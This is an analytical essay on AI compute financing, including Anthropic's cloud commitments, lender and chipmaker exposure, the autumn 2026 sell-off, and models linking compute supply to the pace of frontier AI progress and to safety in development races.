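*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing capacity. These are take-or-pay commitments, so Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, but only as the providers deliver it. If a data center opens late, Anthropic's payments for it start late too.

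Some of Anthropic's contracts will outlast the chips they serve. Global Data Center Hub found that certain agreements for power and dedicated data centers run for 20 years, with yearly price increases and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover. Anthropic's leases on Broadcom equipment run for five years, so it might need four successive sets of chips to use one power contract to the end. A lender to a gas plant built for such a site is relying on Anthropic being able to pay until the mid-2040s.

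Other commitments are easier to cancel. Either side could end Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX during 2026, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. A short notice period would protect Anthropic in a glut, when it could rent more cheaply elsewhere, and SpaceX in a shortage, when it could rent the chips to a customer willing to pay more.

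Companies that avoid long commitments pay more for compute when chips are scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than similar capacity on multi-year contracts. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The loss also reflected a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If Anthropic had bought the same capacity on multi-year contracts for a third less, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

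This price difference encourages developers to sign long contracts during a shortage, when they have the least reason to worry about having too much compute. Anthropic says it has underestimated its compute needs. If every developer responds to such shortfalls by committing to more, they could all overcommit at once, like the shipowners who all ordered vessels when rates were high.

### Customers who can leave

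Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Companies that pay by usage supplied about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). By June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, were about 25 times as large.

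The lack of long contracts has helped Anthropic so far. By September 2026, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, and they could hardly have increased their use so quickly if each increase had required a new agreement. But without long contracts, they could also switch to a cheaper model within weeks. Anthropic is now offering discounts to customers who commit to a fixed minimum spend for several years.

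By a rough calculation, Anthropic would run out of cash during 2030 if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year and it had no costs other than compute. Compute payments would exceed revenue by about $3 billion in the first year. The commitments due between October 2027 and December 2030 average about $117 billion a year, so the gap would then widen to about $49 billion a year. Those shortfalls would use up Anthropic's cash, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion. Salaries and other costs would use it up sooner.

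A healthy business needs to earn more than its compute bill. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was a little over twice its compute spending. To keep that ratio with payments of $117 billion a year, it would need about $234 billion of revenue, or three and a half times its third-quarter rate. That increase is modest compared with its recent growth, since revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters alone. But Anthropic expects growth to slow, and a price war could reduce revenue even while usage rises.

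Chief executive Dario Amodei has acknowledged the danger. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans its compute around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which means it expects to grow faster than planned about nine times out of ten. The commitments have grown more than eightfold since then, so the safety margin may have changed. The plan also depends on accurate forecasts, and a forecast of chip rents has already proved far wrong after one year.

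Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before expenses. That would cover the $49 billion annual shortfall above for a little over a year.

### How OpenAI compares

The best-known figure for OpenAI's planned spending went down, while Anthropic's went up. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

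The new figure covers a shorter period, and spending would probably have been highest in the years it leaves out. Altman was also counting agreements of different kinds, some closer to plans than to firm orders. OpenAI therefore did not necessarily cancel $800 billion of contracts. For the same period, through 2030, Anthropic's filing points to about $452 billion. The two developers' plans are much closer in size than $1.4 trillion and $518 billion suggest, at least on the early 2026 figures for OpenAI.

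Any such change affects the companies that borrowed money based on the earlier plans. A developer can lower its target in one investor presentation, but a landlord that has already started building cannot scale back as quickly.

### How missed revenue would reach lenders and chipmakers

If a developer's customers switched to a cheaper rival and its revenue fell short of the plan, the developer would probably let its short-term compute rentals expire first, since they are its most flexible compute. Neoclouds with short contracts would therefore lose revenue sooner than the hyperscalers, which would still collect their minimum payments.

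A hypothetical neocloud borrowed $4 billion to buy $5 billion of chips. Each year it owes its lenders $1.2 billion and spends $0.3 billion on electricity and upkeep, while its main tenant pays it $1.8 billion. If that tenant leaves and the best replacement offers 30% less, or $1.26 billion, the neocloud will have only $0.96 billion for its lenders after running costs. It may then default even though all its chips are in use.

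The lenders can seize the chips, but they would be selling them when other owners were also in financial trouble. Low resale prices would make all loans secured by chips look riskier, including loans to neoclouds that had kept their tenants. Lenders would then ask for more collateral.

Lenders' simplest protection is a larger down payment. A neocloud with $1 billion of its own money can buy $5 billion of chips if lenders ask for 20% of the price up front, but only $2.5 billion if they ask for 40%. The larger down payment would halve the company's orders even if demand for compute stayed the same.

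A company that can no longer afford the down payment on chips may rent them instead. Renting suits a developer that needs chips right away, but someone else still has to buy them. During a shortage, a hyperscaler with cash would probably take over the canceled orders, so the number of new chips would hardly change, but a few large companies would own more of them. During a glut, the hyperscaler would already have spare chips, so the canceled orders would not be replaced.

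Chipmakers would then receive fewer orders and might have to honor their guarantees at the same time. Hyperscalers that own shares in developers would record losses on those shares, which could make the hyperscalers' bonds harder to sell. Higher interest rates could lead to the same sequence of events even if AI revenue did not fall. For a vehicle with $35 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point higher would add $350 million a year in interest once it has to refinance.

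At the end of the chain, a developer with plenty of cash could rent chips for less than before, unless take-or-pay contracts tied it to the old price. A developer that relied on new funding might be unable to rent them at any price. Even the developer with cash could lose capacity it was counting on if its landlord ran out of money before finishing the building. Anthropic would not have to pay for a data center that never opened, but it would have to find the compute elsewhere.

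How far such a shock would spread depends on whether the hyperscalers are willing to keep spending. They could absorb several neocloud failures with their cash. But they have also signed hundreds of billions of dollars of leases, so if two or three of them stopped spending, it would do far more damage than the loss of any neocloud.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors began to take these risks more seriously in October. On October 14, shares in Dell fell 11%, HPE 8% and NetApp 7% after the bank Barclays lowered its ratings of the three hardware companies (Kobie, 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). CoreWeave lost 15% and Oracle 9% as the fall spread. Barclays estimated that businesses were spending just 5% of their technology budgets on AI, and attributed the hardware makers' strong sales more to expensive memory than to a shift to AI. At about the same time,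 the research firm Gartner warned that demand from businesses and consumers was not keeping up with spending on infrastructure.

The selling resumed in November. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. These falls followed even larger gains. Dell's share price, for example, was still more than 300% higher than a year earlier, even after its October drop.

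Falling share prices hurt builders most when they need to sell new shares. To raise $60 billion, a company must sell 800 million shares at $75, but 1.2 billion at $50. Anthropic aimed to sell shares at $70–78 in mid-November, nearly two weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day, so at least its bankers thought investors would pay that much. A less famous company might have postponed its sale.

Borrowing shows little sign of an investment bust so far. On November 26, after most of the sell-off, the Bank of England published an estimate of more than $305 billion of hyperscaler bonds for 2026. But a yearly total can hide a slowdown in the year's last few weeks, and strong hyperscalers can often still borrow after lenders have turned away weaker companies.

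### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's main worry is how closely AI borrowers now depend on one another. In the November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, its Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread. Government bond yields in several rich countries had already reached their highest levels in almost two decades. The committee thought that AI investment might be pushing up interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital.

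The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' total exposure is just over $4 trillion. According to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), the figure includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It is not a forecast of losses, because many of these obligations pay for data centers that will earn money, and two companies can have obligations that depend on the same asset. In the TPU deal, for example, the vehicle's debt, Anthropic's lease and Broadcom's guarantee all depend on the same chips. Adding up all three would greatly overstate the possible loss, though one failure could still hurt several companies.

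The committee found that the British financial system had so far been resilient and that trouble in one market had mostly not spread to others, despite repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn.

In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter lending, would lower world economic growth by about 0.4 percentage points that year. Such a slowdown would be painful but not a crisis. However, the IMF assumed the size of the fall in share prices, so its estimate does not show how likely a larger one is, and AI companies have borrowed a great deal more since January.

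### Can a test detect a bubble?

Wang and Chen tried to bring some order to the argument over whether AI is a bubble. They define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future income cannot justify:

price = fundamental value + bubble

Nobody can observe fundamental value directly, so Wang and Chen combine several methods. They first sort companies by how much they depend on AI. They then estimate the value of each company's future income and compare it with the market price. They use statistical tests to detect explosive price growth, where each rise tends to feed a larger one. They also search for prices that accelerate while swinging up and down ever faster, a pattern that some researchers associate with coming crashes. In the last two steps, they measure hype, for example through news coverage and share sales, and assess whether capital spending can pay for itself.

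These methods would sort each part of the industry into one of four groups, from a "buildout" backed by plausible income to a "fragile bubble" that depends on continued funding. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They consider the valuations of private developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centers riskier than the leading chip companies, which already earn large profits.

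However, they did not run the tests they proposed. Their verdict is an informed judgment based on earlier research and on company figures up to May 2026, and it predates the autumn sell-off.

Analysts could run the tests and still disagree widely. Suppose a company will earn $10 billion next year and investors want a return of 10%. If its earnings grow by 5% a year forever, it is worth $200 billion. If they grow by 7%, it is worth $333 billion. At a price of $333 billion, an analyst who expects 5% growth would see a huge bubble, while one who expects 7% would see none. Tests of price patterns don't require a growth forecast, but they cannot distinguish an irrational boom from a young company whose earnings are growing extremely fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. If its share price had grown as fast, any such test would have classified it as explosive.

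Price tests are still useful as warnings. Research cited by Wang and Chen found that a crash became more likely after an industry's share prices rose sharply, although average returns were not necessarily lower. An investor might reasonably accept those odds, but they are worse for a lender, which shares in the losses but not the gains.

A test of share prices also cannot show whether there are too many data centers. Investors could overpay for Anthropic while every chip it rents is busy, or value it correctly while cloud companies build twice the capacity its customers need. Wang and Chen's payback test comes closer, but it requires figures on idle chips and AI revenue that most hyperscalers do not publish.

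## How the supply of compute affects the speed of frontier AI

If a crash in AI investment slowed the growth of compute, the most capable models would probably improve more slowly too. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much progress relies on compute. Between 2019 and 2025, AI capabilities and the compute behind them both grew at steady exponential rates, which suggests a close link. But in 2026 Anthropic roughly doubled its rate of progress without speeding up the growth of its training compute. Some forecasters now expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027. If those systems can make up for the slower growth of compute, a crash might slow progress very little.

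### A model linking compute to progress

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a relationship between time horizons and compute. They start from training:

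Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon and C is the number of operations a developer spends on training. A measures algorithmic efficiency, and it doubles when a new method halves the compute needed for the same result. F is whatever function converts "effective compute", A × C, into a time horizon.

Better algorithms come from research, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that its only input is experimental compute, E:

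growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If E stayed constant, A would keep rising but ever more slowly. A can grow at a steady rate only if E grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, in which case A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

Finally, suppose that each 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

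growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ must be roughly constant, because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates for years. Halving the exponential growth rate of compute therefore halves that of time horizons. A company's compute growth rate halves, for example, if its compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year. Algorithmic progress takes some months to settle at its new pace.

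They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. Ten times as much training compute would then make time horizons about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stayed the same. If experimental compute also rose tenfold, algorithms would eventually become about nine times as efficient, and time horizons would be nearly eight times as long.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

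Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and time horizon in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so on a chart with logarithmic scales, each family should form a straight line, and both lines should have the same slope.

The data roughly fit this prediction. Across 30 data points spanning a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, a single slope explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (a shared-slope R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit). But Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and they measured the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does.

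The lines also flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949. Allowing for diminishing returns to compute improved the fit a little more and lengthened the delays forecast for developers short of chips. Under OpenAI's projected compute slowdown, the forecast delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

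None of this tests the assumption that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. That assumption matters more for a bust, because it rules out researchers, human or AI, keeping up the pace with fewer chips.

### How long a slowdown would delay progress

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Going from 8-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, or about a month of full-time work, takes almost 4.4 doublings, which is about 31 months at that rate. If compute growth halved, the doubling time would increase to 14 months and the same progress would take 61 months.

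Time horizons have since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 data, puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report that two of them estimated the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. More recent rates are harder to estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

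| Doubling time before the slowdown | From 8-hour to 167-hour tasks | If growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025 trend) | 31 months | 61 months | 31 months |
| 4.5 months | 20 months | 39 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 18 months | 35 months | 18 months |
| 3.5 months | 15 months | 31 months | 15 months |

Whitfill and colleagues also applied their model to OpenAI's spending forecast from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the time needed to reach them falls after compute growth slows.

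The dates are already doubtful because OpenAI's plans and the pace of progress have both changed, but the pattern should also hold in a bust. Companies would still receive many of the chips they had ordered beforehand, so models due within a year or so might arrive nearly on time, while later ones could be delayed by years.

### Progress that outran compute

The faster doubling of time horizons since 2024 does not fit the model well. Compute and time horizons had both been growing three- to fourfold a year. Time horizons then began to grow about tenfold a year, although compute costs grew no faster than before.

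*METR Time Horizons* suggests that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning used only a small part of training compute at first, so developers could expand it many times over without raising the total much. The gains should slow once it takes up a large share. Even so, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. Compute could still determine the speed of progress over a decade, even if a new method let progress outpace compute growth for a few years.

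Another possible explanation by late 2026 was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

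METR's main public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

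METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result also surprised close observers of the field. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

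### Can AI researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They say the model holds only until such a process begins.

They also accounted for the work of human researchers. Using an estimate that labor accounts for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research at OpenAI and compute for one-third, they found that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute.

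AI could make the supply of research labor grow much faster. Suppose compute has been growing 3.5-fold a year and its growth then halves. With the same estimates, time horizons would keep growing at their old pace if effective research labor grew almost sixfold a year. No company could hire that fast, but AI might increase effective research labor at that rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites Anthropic surveys in which employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, a rate of more than sevenfold a year. But coding is only one part of research, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt's estimate for AI research labor as a whole was 1.7 times.

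More labor is also less useful without chips to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles a research team's effective labor but the team's compute stays the same, the team makes progress about 46% faster. To progress twice as fast, the team would also need twice the compute. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas therefore has good reason to give them more chips.

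Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did so, and that METR's 80% includes the effect of those extra chips. If research compute rose in step with AI's contribution to labor, AI itself accounts for 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the whole acceleration, and compute accounts for 36% of the whole. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experimental compute remains a possible cause.

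The main weakness of Tadepalli's argument is that he assumes Anthropic could get more chips at a constant cost. In 2026 it had to pay high short-term rents or divert chips from serving its users, so it may have added less research compute than he thinks. AI's contribution would then be larger than he estimates. Tadepalli calculates that METR's 80% figure would be right if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold each time Anthropic doubled its research compute.

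In estimating the effect of a bust or a severe shortage, how fast progress would have been without the extra chips matters more than how credit for the speedup is divided between AI and compute. By Greenblatt's formula, if AI and extra compute together made progress 1.7 times as fast, the same AI without the extra compute would have made it about 1.34 times as fast, so roughly half of the gain would have disappeared. The loss would be larger if labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula implies.

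*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against the compute-only model, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli thinks METR saw no shortage of experimental compute because Anthropic could keep adding more. If so, the finding might not hold in a bust.

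Some algorithmic improvements also bring their full benefit only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, developers would stop getting such gains. But Davidson guesses that companies reassess their algorithms every few months, and training runs grow only a little in that time, so he thinks little of the companies' measured progress comes from scale.

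The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's report as a reason to expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of these forecasters now expect that in 2027 AI systems will probably become better at AI research than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down.

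That forecast relies heavily on one redacted report about one company, and the forecasters warn that their hurried modeling may contain errors. Their August version also rated very fast progress less likely, because it took into account that a developer has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. But if they are right about 2027, most of the chips that matter are already in data centers or on order, and a bust that began that year would come too late to delay that milestone much.

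### How little compute a frontier model needs

Anthropic has since revealed that its training runs are smaller than outsiders thought. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable at the time.

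The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more.

If an H100 completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours. At $2.35 an hour, the typical rent on a one-year contract in March 2026, the run would cost about $163 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's total computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion. The run would cost less than 2% of that.

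Most of the remaining compute went to serving users or running experiments, which developers use to find the algorithms that make training cheap. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training accounts for only a tenth of research compute. Cheap training runs therefore do not prove that Anthropic could have made the same progress with far fewer chips. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

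The two inputs are also hard to separate in the historical data. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. At 3.5, a run of 10^26 operations in 2026 would be as effective as one 43 times larger three years earlier. If those algorithms came from experiments that used ever more compute, a developer that lost access to chips would eventually lose much of this yearly gain too.

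Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that algorithmic progress could speed up even while training runs stay the same size, as AI takes over more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, a bust that only prevented larger training runs would do little to slow frontier AI. To slow it more, a bust would have to reduce experiments or the money to pay for them.

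### Moving chips between users and research

A rich developer could keep training frontier models through a bust. Even a run ten times larger than 10^26 operations would cost about $1.6 billion at the same rent, little more than 1% of Anthropic's cash. Revenue from users would also help. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But that growth also paid for experiments. If revenue stopped growing and investors withdrew, a developer would probably find it easier to pay for its next big training run than to continue the steady expansion of research compute that had made each new model better.

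Long contracts could push even more chips into research. The developer described earlier has 100,000 chips and uses half to serve users and half for research. If its users need a fifth less compute and it has promised to pay for all its chips, 10,000 of them would sit idle. The developer could sublet them, but they would fetch little in a glut. Using them for experiments would cost almost nothing extra and raise its research compute by 20%. A fall in demand for AI products could therefore speed up research for a while, as long as the developer could still pay its researchers.

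In a shortage, paying users compete with research for chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.7 times its compute spending. If half of that spending went to serving users, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about $3.40. Giving those chips to researchers would have cost the company that revenue immediately, in return for a better model some months later. A developer short of cash might not be able to go without the revenue for that long.

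Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how much these shifts matter. The table holds labor constant and counts training compute as research compute.

| Situation | Change in research compute | Change in the rate of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage: users take 10,000 of the 50,000 research chips | −20% | −10% |
| Falling demand: users give up 10,000 chips to research | +20% | +9% |
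| Glut: rents halve and the research budget stays the same | +100% | +37% |
| Bust during a shortage: the budget halves and rents stay the same | −50% | −27% |
| Bust during a glut: the budget and rents both halve | None | None |

The last two rows show that a bust slows a developer less if it comes with a glut of chips. A developer that loses half its research budget can still run all its experiments if chip prices also halve. If chips stay scarce, it loses more than a quarter of its speed, and even more if it has to lay off researchers.

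Outsiders know little about how developers divide their chips among different uses. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Anthropic has since published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

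Reallocation also complicates proposals to slow AI down deliberately. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety work and for customers. They prefer a broad definition of capabilities work because a narrow one would give companies a reason to relabel it. A market crash would not limit how companies divide their remaining compute, so a developer might lose a third of its total while protecting its research and giving up its least profitable users.

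### Could a slowdown end in a sudden jump?

A compute overhang is computing capacity that is not yet used for frontier AI but could quickly be. Some people worry that slowing AI would create one. If chips kept piling up while training runs stayed the same size, a developer could later use them all at once. Several years of progress might then happen in months, leaving little time to test each new level of capability.

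The size of the jump depends on what continues during the slowdown. Suppose training runs, which would normally grow fourfold a year, stay the same size for two years. The estimates by Whitfill and colleagues imply the following jumps when larger runs resume.

| What continues for those two years | Growth in effective compute by the end | Jump in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock grows only 1.5-fold a year; algorithms stand still | 2.25-fold | 1.4-fold |
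| Chip stock grows fourfold a year; algorithms stand still | 16-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Chip stock grows fourfold a year; algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 196-fold | 11-fold |

The first row resembles an investment bust, which limits the overhang because companies stop building. The last row resembles a deliberate pause in large training runs while construction and research continue. Its 11-fold jump is about what two years of doubling every seven months would have brought anyway. So even the largest of these overhangs would let developers catch up with the old trend but not overtake it, and the danger for safety is how fast they would catch up.

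Kaplan's figures make the worry more serious, because a glut would put the necessary hardware within reach of many more companies. By JPMorgan's estimates, manufacturers will have shipped about 26 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026 together. If 1% of them stood idle, and each was only as fast as an H100, the idle chips could complete 10^26 operations in about 11 days. Most of these companies would still lack Anthropic's algorithms, and chips scattered across many buildings are much harder to use for a single training run.

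The rise of reinforcement learning may have been a small overhang of this kind. Developers already had plenty of chips and found a better use for them, and time horizons grew much faster for a couple of years. This fits a jump after a slowdown, although a new method triggered it rather than the end of a pause.

There is less historical support for an overhang. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies past technologies for lessons about AI, looked for overhangs in other fields and found no clear example. This is only weak evidence against one in AI, because few technologies have stopped advancing while their most important input kept getting cheaper. But two earlier cases are also evidence against an overhang, since extra capacity sped up traffic only briefly on the Swiss academic network and left many of China's new data centers idle.

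A long bust would also shrink some of the overhang. Chips age, researchers find other jobs, and chipmakers cancel factories that take years to replace. A developer that returned after three years might find plenty of old chips for its first large training run but face a severe shortage when it tried to grow further.

A deliberate pause has fewer of these problems. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the training of its next model over safety concerns and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which cites Ars Technica. Very little unused capacity builds up in a few weeks. If Anthropic extended the pause to a year while its contracted data centers kept opening, it could resume with several times as many chips as it had when it stopped.

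## What models of a development race say about cheap and scarce compute

The supply of compute may also affect how careful developers are. A developer that gets more chips for its money could use them to test its AI systems more thoroughly or to get further ahead of its rivals. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, in which several developers compete for a prize and any of them might cause a disaster that hurts them all. These models cannot predict how likely a disaster is, because most of their inputs are assumptions. But they help explain when cheap compute, fewer rivals or a bigger lead would make a race safer.

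Race pressure is an assumption in the models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a possible problem for real AI companies too.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

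A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. To beat that score, the follower would have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.3, and would then succeed about 30% of the time. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.3. The follower therefore gains nothing by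 reducing its safety, but it would gain if the leader's safety level were above 0.6. If the follower's capability were 0.8, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2.

With n teams, and µ at least as large as e, the average risk of disaster is:

risk = 1 − µ / [e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n]

For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, this gives a risk of 1 − 0.667 + 0.083, or about 42%. The table compares this with the risk when teams know less, again with µ = 1.

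| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. The risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capabilities or their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to cut corners on safety.

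More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Armstrong and colleagues gave the teams no budget. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, had developers buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety:

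p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A developer uses Xp compute on performance, p, and Xs compute on safety, s. Safety is measured as the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance that it does not cause one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to extra compute.

θ measures the safety tax, or how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. It could even be negative if customers rejected unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

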